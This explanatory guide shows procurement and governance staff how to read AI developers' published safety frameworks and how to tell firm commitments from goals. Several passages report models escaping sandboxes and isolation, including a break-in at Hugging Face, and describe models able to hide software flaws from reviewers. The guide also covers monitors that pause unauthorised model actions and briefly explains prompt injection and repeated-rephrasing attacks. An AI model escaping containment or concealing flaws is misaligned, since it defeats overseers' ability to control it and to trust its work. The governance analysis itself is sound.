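# Using AI developers' published safety commitments in vendor due diligence and governance records

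## What do AI developers publish about safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Businesses use their models to write software, draft documents, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can be dangerous, since a model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI as AI capable enough that it could put public safety at severe risk.

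Since 2023, frontier developers have published documents about how they test for such dangers, what protections they apply and when they would hold a model back. They write these mostly for governments, researchers and the public. OpenAI, for instance, says at the start of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it shares what it learns so that society can make informed choices about new risks.

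Companies that want to buy access to a model also use developers' safety documents, both in vendor due diligence and in governance records. Vendor due diligence is the set of checks a customer makes on a supplier before signing and during the contract. These usually cover the supplier's finances, security and handling of personal data, and for an AI supplier they may extend to the safety of the model itself. The customer then writes a governance record, which states what it decided about an AI system, on what evidence, and who is responsible. This could be a board paper, an entry in a risk register or a file for the auditor.

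### How a model reaches a business

The simplest way for a business to get access to an AI model is to sign a contract with the developer. Either the business's staff use the developer's own product, such as ChatGPT, or the business's software sends requests to the developer's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Other businesses use a cloud platform from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies host models from several developers and sell access to them alongside storage and computing power, so the customer's contract is with the cloud company. A business can also acquire a model without looking for one, as part of another company's software. An accounting package or a help-desk tool may send text to a model in the background, and the buyer may have to ask which model it is.

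OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines inference providers as companies that host and run models, and deployers as companies that serve models, or applications built on them, to end users. Procurement staff need a broader definition of deployer that covers any organisation that uses an AI model in its own work or products but did not develop it. Under this definition, an insurer is a deployer if its claims staff use such a model to summarise letters, even if no policyholder uses it.

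A hospital might buy a transcription tool from a company that rents access to an Anthropic model through a cloud platform. The hospital's contract is only with the tool's maker, but the safety framework comes from Anthropic.

A safeguard can also work differently depending on how the customer accesses the model. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to catch unauthorised actions by the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

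### The kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, whatever the developer calls it. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. It covers catastrophic risks, by which the company means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Some developers also publish a compliance framework to meet a legal duty, and this may differ from the voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The harms it covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

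A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card that OpenAI (2026) released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3 has a dated change log. On September 29 the company added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, so a customer who saved the card on launch day has an incomplete copy.

A risk report covers a developer's models together and explains the developer's decisions about them. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models, and to explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It may redact parts of the public version but has committed to disclosing each redaction.

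Other documents concern everyday use. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. Anthropic's prohibits fraud and incitement to violence, among other things. A description of intended behaviour sets out how a developer wants its model to act. On its Transparency Hub, a public page about its practices, Anthropic (2026) points to Claude's Constitution, which describes the values, knowledge and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. Readers can check the system card for evidence of how closely Claude matches that description.

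The remaining types will be familiar to anyone who has bought business software. A trust-centre page collects security certificates and audit reports. For example, Anthropic's Trust Center holds the results of independent assessments of the company's cybersecurity. Commercial terms are the contract. Under Anthropic's terms, customers own the outputs they receive, and the company treats their content as confidential.

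### Where safety frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release with the help of outside experts, to report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The commitments did not specify what test result would be bad enough to stop a release. Researchers later scored the companies on how well they kept their promises.

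METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed a way to fill that gap the same year, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to try it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of protections. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

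Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices law.

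The table follows METR's list, with newer versions for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Safety framework | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
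| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
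| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outcomes; insecure code |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattacks |
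| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons |

Developers can use the same name for different kinds of documents, which can mislead anyone who keeps records. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is its safety framework, while OpenAI's document of the same name is its compliance framework.

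Developers also revise their safety policies. METR's online index, *Published company policies*, shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so a record that cites the policy without a version number could refer to any of nine texts. Meta and xAI have also been revising their frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* counted both among five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. However, the institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions.

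Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are missing from the table. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework concerns on-device AI. An index like this can be out of date, so a buyer should check the developer's own site before recording that no framework exists.

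### How a framework works

Most frameworks are based on a developer's promise to put certain protections in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good example because the company reported on it as it went along.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for each type of risk it tracks. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and that one at the Critical level could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to count as Critical:

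- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Before it was certain, it tightened security around the model and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. In later tests Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold.

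OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on the safeguards. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided that the safeguards as a whole were good enough and released Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

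OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks that summer. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the pause both to the threshold and to internal tests in which the company's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same post, OpenAI says it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

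The Astra case is fair evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does, but the evidence is the developer's own account. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it, and decided when the remaining risk was small enough. Its standard for that final decision, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, leaves a good deal to judgment.

Frameworks differ most over what happens when the safeguards are not ready. All twelve on METR's list provide for protections on released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" intended to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. When the company judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can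 already do. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

### Why a customer might cite one

A developer's safety documents are often the fullest public account of how a model was trained and whether it could help someone build a weapon. Customers have few other sources on severe risks, because they cannot observe the training or test for such dangers themselves. The documents also carry dates and version numbers, so an auditor can establish exactly what a customer relied on more easily than with a sales call.

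Customers also have a more practical reason to read a framework, because the safeguards it triggers can affect the service they are paying for. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A deployer planning to run overnight jobs through the API had good reason to read that warning before going live.

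A customer's risk register usually records how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks often don't state how test results translate into either. The customer has to estimate both for its own use of the model.

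## Which of these commitments matter to a business customer?

Procurement teams mostly ask AI vendors about data, security and reliability, while safety frameworks mostly cover weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A few of the commitments in those frameworks still affect a customer's own risks, some quite directly.

### What buyers ask

Many companies start from a standard questionnaire. Shared Assessments, a membership body for people who vet suppliers, publishes one of the most common, the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG). The 2024 edition added a section on AI, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2024*. The 2026 edition, which Shared Assessments announced in *Coming Soon* (2025), refers to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and covers how a vendor collects data and how it trains, deploys and monitors its models. Vendors must also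 show that they know which of their own suppliers they depend on, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*, which matters when a vendor rents its model from another company.

FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, has a shorter process in its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024). The buyer first scores its planned use of the tool from 1 to 3 in five areas, including confidential data and business resilience. The highest score determines how many questions the vendor gets. A low-risk vendor has to name the underlying model and answer basic questions about privacy and security. A high-risk vendor must also explain how it retains data, keeps logs and manages changes. None of the guide's seven categories of questions is about catastrophic misuse.

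The questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, comes closest to the developers' own concerns. It has 320 questions based on a catalogue of 247 security controls (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). Thirteen of the controls concern the model itself, including the protection of its weights and defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Vendors must also justify their answers and give evidence (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, 2026).

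Surveys show similar priorities. Ncontracts (2026), which sells risk-management software, surveyed 173 people in financial services and asked for their top three worries about vendors' AI. The results appear in Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026):

| Worry about vendors' AI | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 83% |
| Compliance and regulation | 66% |
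| Operational failure | 61% |
| Unexplained model decisions | 54% |
| Bias and fairness | 44% |

Most of these firms (72%) have the more basic problem of only partly knowing which of their vendors use AI. About half of the firms now collect documents from vendors on their use of AI, up from 36% a year earlier.

Rules for suppliers have changed more slowly. In September 2025, Ethisphere, which assesses corporate ethics programmes, reported that 15% of companies had AI safeguards in their code of conduct for third parties (*New Report Reveals 85% of Ethics & Compliance Teams Are Exposed*, 2025). According to newer Ethisphere figures in Petre's *An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer* (2026), that share has risen to 24%, and 51% of companies now include AI as a risk in third-party due diligence. In their third-party codes of conduct, 86% reserve a right to audit, so most can audit a supplier's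 AI but have no AI safeguards in the code to audit it against.

The newer figures, and probably the 15%, come from Ethisphere's list of the World's Most Ethical Companies. The list had 136 members in 2025, according to Ethisphere Magazine's *Summer 2025* (2025). Companies not on the list have probably done less.

### What the frameworks leave out

Developers openly say that their frameworks are narrow. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't meant to be comprehensive, and that its usage policy and research on social impacts deal with other concerns. OpenAI limits its Preparedness Framework to abilities that create new risks of severe harm. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, partly by limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

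A buyer won't find a promise in developers' safety frameworks that the model will add up an invoice correctly or that the service will stay online. Most also leave out bias, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

The harms in the frameworks are also much larger than those in a typical risk register. A mistaken payment of $2 million could ruin a small company, but it is only 0.2% of the $1 billion loss in OpenAI's compliance framework. The customer may be held responsible for the mistake. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), businesses are accountable for the outputs of AI tools they buy from others.

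### How a commitment can reach the customer

The security of model weights affects customers mostly indirectly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so customers, like everyone else, face better-equipped attackers. The theft wouldn't in itself reveal a customer's prompts. However, OpenAI runs a single security programme for model weights, training data and customer data, so evidence of how well it protects the weights is also some evidence of how well it protects the rest.

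In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its main security standard, according to its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). A customer worried about a rogue employee at the vendor therefore needs other evidence.

Safeguards against misuse can make it harder for criminals to use a model to attack the customer. They can also get in the way of the customer's own work, as with OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, can block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass it to another model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions and accepts that it will sometimes affect harmless requests. A drug company could run into these blocks every day, even if a law firm might never notice them.

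Forrester, a research and advisory firm, describes these safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate, because Anthropic sets the sensitivity. The safeguards also aren't designed around the customer's own rules. The developer's filter for weapons questions, for example, won't stop someone from talking a retailer's chatbot into an undeserved refund. Forrester advises companies to add their own controls for anything they want to detect or prevent.

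Tests for unwanted agent behaviour matter most to customers who use a model as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. Anthropic has committed to describing in its risk reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. OpenAI's compliance framework sorts models into three tiers by the risk of losing control of them. At the second tier, a model can hide flaws in software well enough to get past an expert reviewer. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

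Both companies are mainly concerned with much larger harms than a customer's corrupted accounts. Anthropic's threshold covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, and the company expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies. Still, a model that can hide a flaw from its developer can probably hide one from a customer, so the test results are useful to customers too. But the results don't show whether a customer has given its own agent too much access.

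Incident-reporting commitments are of limited help to business customers because the developer may not tell them about incidents. OpenAI looks for safety incidents through automated monitoring, staff reports and customers' support tickets, among other channels. It reports incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, and considers whether to contact anyone else. A customer could therefore report a fault and never hear that others had the same one. For breaches involving stored prompts, Anthropic's *Covered Models* refers customers to their own agreements with the company. Ethisphere suggests asking for a contract clause that requires notice of incidents within 72 hours.

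A model change can disrupt work that the customer has already tested, because a new version may respond differently to the same prompt. Anthropic released two new versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. A hospital can't learn from a new version's system card when the maker of its transcription tool will switch to that version. Forrester warns that any software vendor could make such a switch overnight.

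Buyers have started to ask about changes to model versions. In March 2026 ProcessUnity, which makes vendor-assessment software, added a question about whether the vendor keeps an auditable log of all its model versions. Petre's *Third-Party AI Governance* recommends asking at every renewal whether the customer can stay on a fixed version and how the vendor would undo a bad change.

### When safety monitoring needs the customer's data

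Data retention is the clearest example of a safety measure changing the terms of the service. Many regulated companies had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer processes a prompt and then discards it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. Forrester reported at the time that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out.

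Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Automated systems check the stored data. A small group of approved staff can read it only in controlled circumstances, such as after a system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

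The rule also applies on cloud platforms. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud provider. On Microsoft's platform, a customer with zero retention has to set up a separate subscription to use these models.

As of November 2026, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable for their own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may be able to pass this on to their business customers, so the hospital would have to ask the maker of its tool. Anthropic is introducing a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts about possible misuse then go to the customer, who needs staff to handle them.

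OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system, then in testing with early customers, that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the prompts or responses. A buyer comparing OpenAI and Anthropic on confidentiality would also have to compare their safety monitoring.

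The table lists the six kinds of commitment. Some developers do not make all six, and a commitment's wording can be weaker than its label suggests.

| Commitment | Where to look | Customer risk it bears on | Risk it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Safety framework; compliance framework | Attackers using a stolen model without safeguards | Leaks of the customer's own prompts and files |
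| Safeguards against misuse | Safety framework; system card | Criminal use of the model; blocked legitimate work | Abuse of the customer's own application |
| Tests for unwanted agent behaviour | System card; risk report | Agents that exceed their instructions or conceal errors | Ordinary mistakes; excessive permissions |
| Incident reporting | Compliance framework | Serious failures that could recur at the customer | Direct notice to the customer; compensation |
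| Notice of model changes | System card; vendor's list of models | Work that depends on an older model's behaviour | A software supplier's unannounced switch |
| Data retention for safety monitoring | Vendor's data-retention pages | Confidentiality; promises to the customer's own clients | Copies that other suppliers keep |

### Do safety frameworks belong in procurement?

A risk manager could make a good case for ignoring safety frameworks. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the public suffers, and an insurer is no safer for having declined to buy access to the model. Having a framework also doesn't help a buyer choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since all three have one.

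Vendor-risk teams also have limited time. In the Ncontracts survey, 63% of vendor-risk programmes had only one or two dedicated staff, and over half of all programmes dealt with at least 300 vendors. Time spent on weapons thresholds leaves less for the data terms. According to KPMG's *Global Third-Party Risk Management Survey* (2026), regulation and cyber risk also drive most of this work.

Forrester, by contrast, recommends that when an ordinary software vendor switches to a model like Fable 5, its customers move it to a different risk tier, assess it specifically for AI and write safety obligations into its contract. After the switch, those customers depend on safety practices they have never examined.

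Frameworks can also show how a vendor makes decisions. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also has channels for employees to report possible breaches of its safety policy. A buyer would welcome similar arrangements at any critical supplier.

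A safety framework doesn't show that a developer's service is reliable day to day. A company can test its models carefully for biological weapons risks and still have frequent outages. Until someone checks it, a framework is only weak evidence of good management in general, much like a well-written policy from any other supplier.

The better argument is still that safety decisions can change the product. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The 30-day rule took effect about two months later. The announcement didn't say what the report recommended, but a bank that relied on zero retention and saw the announcement could have asked its account manager about the report in April.

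Customers should read more of the commitments when the use is riskier, much as FS-ISAC's questionnaire gets longer as the risk rises. For a tool that drafts marketing copy, recording which model the tool runs on and which framework applies is probably enough. Before giving an agent access to payments or patient records, a customer should read the parts on agent testing, monitoring and data retention, and can usually skip the weapons thresholds.

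## How can a reader tell a firm commitment from a goal?

A customer has to work out what a developer has promised in the relevant parts of its safety framework, because similar wording can commit the developer to very different things. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" and "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken the first promise, but it is hard to say what would break the second.

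### Six questions for each clause

A reader can find the difference by taking one clause at a time and asking:

1. Who acts? "We" means the developer. "A frontier developer should" means the whole industry.
2. What is the verb? "Will" and "must" create a duty, "aim" and "expect" state a goal, and "may" leaves the developer free to do nothing.
3. What triggers the duty? It could be a date, a new model or a test result.
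4. What conditions or exceptions apply? Common ones are "where appropriate" and "when feasible", and some exceptions sit in footnotes.
5. Who decides whether the trigger or an exception applies?
6. What public evidence would show that the developer did it?

A sentence that uses "will" can still state only a goal, depending on the words that follow. Anthropic is stating goals when it says it "will strive" to advance its recommendations for the industry and "will try to work toward" having outside reviews finished before its board reviews a risk report.

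Some statements leave out who must act. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it believes structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It doesn't say who should require the documentation, and it calls safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risk) an "aspirational north star". A customer can't conclude from this that OpenAI has a safety case for the model it sells.

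The decision-makers are nearly always inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name.

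A developer can make a clear commitment without publishing evidence that it kept it. Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't commit to publishing the findings, so a customer who wants them will have to ask. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year. The version list on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework* shows no gap longer than nine months, which fits the promise. The review should also cover whether the company followed the framework, but a new version number doesn't show that.

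Most clauses fall into five classes. In a firm commitment, the developer says it will do a specified thing, without making it depend on competitors or on its own later judgment. A conditional commitment applies only if something else happens, such as a model reaching a capability threshold. A goal is something the developer says it aims to achieve but does not bind itself to. The other two classes are recommendations to the industry and descriptions of the developer's present practice or position.

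Conditional commitments vary the most in firmness. One that depends on a public event is nearly firm, while one that depends on the developer's own opinion can be little more than a goal. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". A customer therefore can't assume anyone outside OpenAI has tested a particular model, and should check the system card to find out.

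### Six clauses from the current frameworks

The first thing to check is the version. The latest versions are Anthropic's 3.4 (effective July 8, 2026), Google DeepMind's 3.1 (April 17, 2026) and OpenAI's 2 (April 15, 2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) described its framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but the revision it announced in August is due to replace this text. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's models are now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

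Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports is a firm commitment because the reports are due on a schedule and anyone can check the date on the latest one. Each report must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. But the promise doesn't limit how much risk the models can pose. Anthropic could keep it by reporting on time that a model poses a significant risk, and it has committed to saying so if it believes that.

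Anthropic's commitment to outside review of those reports is conditional. It must complete a full review, with at least one external reviewer, whenever a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, which makes the commitment stronger than if one executive decided alone. Anthropic will ask the reviewer to publish its comments, so customers should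 be able to read them.

OpenAI's commitment to halt development is also conditional. Under its framework, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself and, read strictly, the clause requires it only to specify the safeguards before resuming development. A separate clause contains the test of whether they work well enough.

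A reader would have had difficulty predicting from this clause that OpenAI would pause only some of its work on Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, had identified part of the problem. It found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but complained that the sections on safeguards didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

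Descriptions go out of date. In the same framework, OpenAI states that it does "not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". That was its position in April 2025, but it stopped being true when OpenAI placed Astra at that level. The same sentence adds that OpenAI expects to update the document before any model reaches that level, but Version 2 was still in force when Astra did. OpenAI broke no promise here, since it had only said what it expected, but a customer who had copied the sentence into a risk register as an assurance would have been wrong about both the models' capabilities and the update.

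Google DeepMind's clause on warning governments is a goal. The company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help safety. The company decides whether the risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether sharing would help. Any warning would probably be confidential, so a customer would be unlikely to learn of it.

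The sixth clause is a recommendation to the industry. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, and says the whole field must adopt this level. Level 4 is high on a scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. Google DeepMind can go ahead with a lower level if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, so a buyer shouldn't record that Google protects such models at Level 4.

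| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Public evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | The calendar | No decision needed | A dated report | Firm commitment |
| Anthropic will obtain outside review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | The model's abilities and the redactions | Anthropic's executives, board or Trust | The reviewer's comments | Conditional commitment |
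| OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | A model at the Critical level | OpenAI's leadership, on advice | OpenAI's own announcements | Conditional commitment |
| OpenAI has no models at the Critical level | None | No decision needed | Later system cards and announcements | Description, now out of date |
| Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | A model at a critical level | Google DeepMind | Probably none | Goal |
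| Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 4 for models that automate its research | A model with that ability | Each developer | None required | Recommendation to the industry |

In these frameworks, the firmest clauses tend to be about procedure, while clauses about stopping work are mostly conditional. Anthropic, for instance, binds itself quite tightly to publishing reports, disclosing redactions and investigating employees' complaints. Some firm clauses cover safeguards instead. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its present protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who gets exemptions, and payments to people who find weaknesses. It may change the specific measures, but the replacements must be at least as robust. Procedural promises are still useful because an outsider can usually tell whether a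 report appeared but can rarely tell whether a filter has become weaker.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's policy needs extra care to read because one table contains both the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Each capability threshold has a row. The middle column lists Anthropic's plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, and the right-hand column lists its recommendations.

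In the row on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments differ greatly from its recommendations to the industry. The row covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic commits on its own to extending protections at least as strong as its present ones to the most likely routes to such a weapon, and to advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models won't make such an attack significantly more likely, which would probably mean protecting the model weights at roughly RAND's Level 4. A customer who reads the row too quickly could mistake that recommended level of security for one Anthropic has committed to.

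Earlier versions had no such split. As late as version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate protections. It dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but the change leaves customers with a weaker promise.

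Even the middle column isn't all firm commitments. For models that could automate AI research, it says Anthropic will achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical development work and uses AI to search them for problems. The wording sounds firm, but a footnote says the column only summarises plans found elsewhere, and the rest of the policy doesn't mention this one. It presumably comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of targets that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's firm commitment is to report whether it meets those targets. It also says it will strive not to make a target easier just because it is going to miss it.

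### Clauses about competitors

All three frameworks allow other companies' behaviour to affect what the developer does, so a customer can't judge the safeguards from the developer's intentions alone.

Anthropic describes three situations in which its competitors' positions add to its duties. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily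 delay anything.

Under these clauses, a single rival with a comparable model and poor safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that is not a commitment to pause. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

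OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows it to reduce its safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first assess that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI doesn't attach these conditions to that judgment.

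When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it routinely compares the model with other companies' models, and a competitor's weak protections can count in favour of release. It may also accept security below its recommended level if other developers apply the same level to similar models. It doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the other developer.

If a bank's approval of a model rests on a particular safeguard, its chance of learning that the safeguard has become weaker depends on the developer. If OpenAI used its competitor clause, there should be a public statement. Anthropic commits either to follow the practices described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report, which could be months away. With Google DeepMind, the bank would need its own arrangement for finding out.

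### How the frameworks scored

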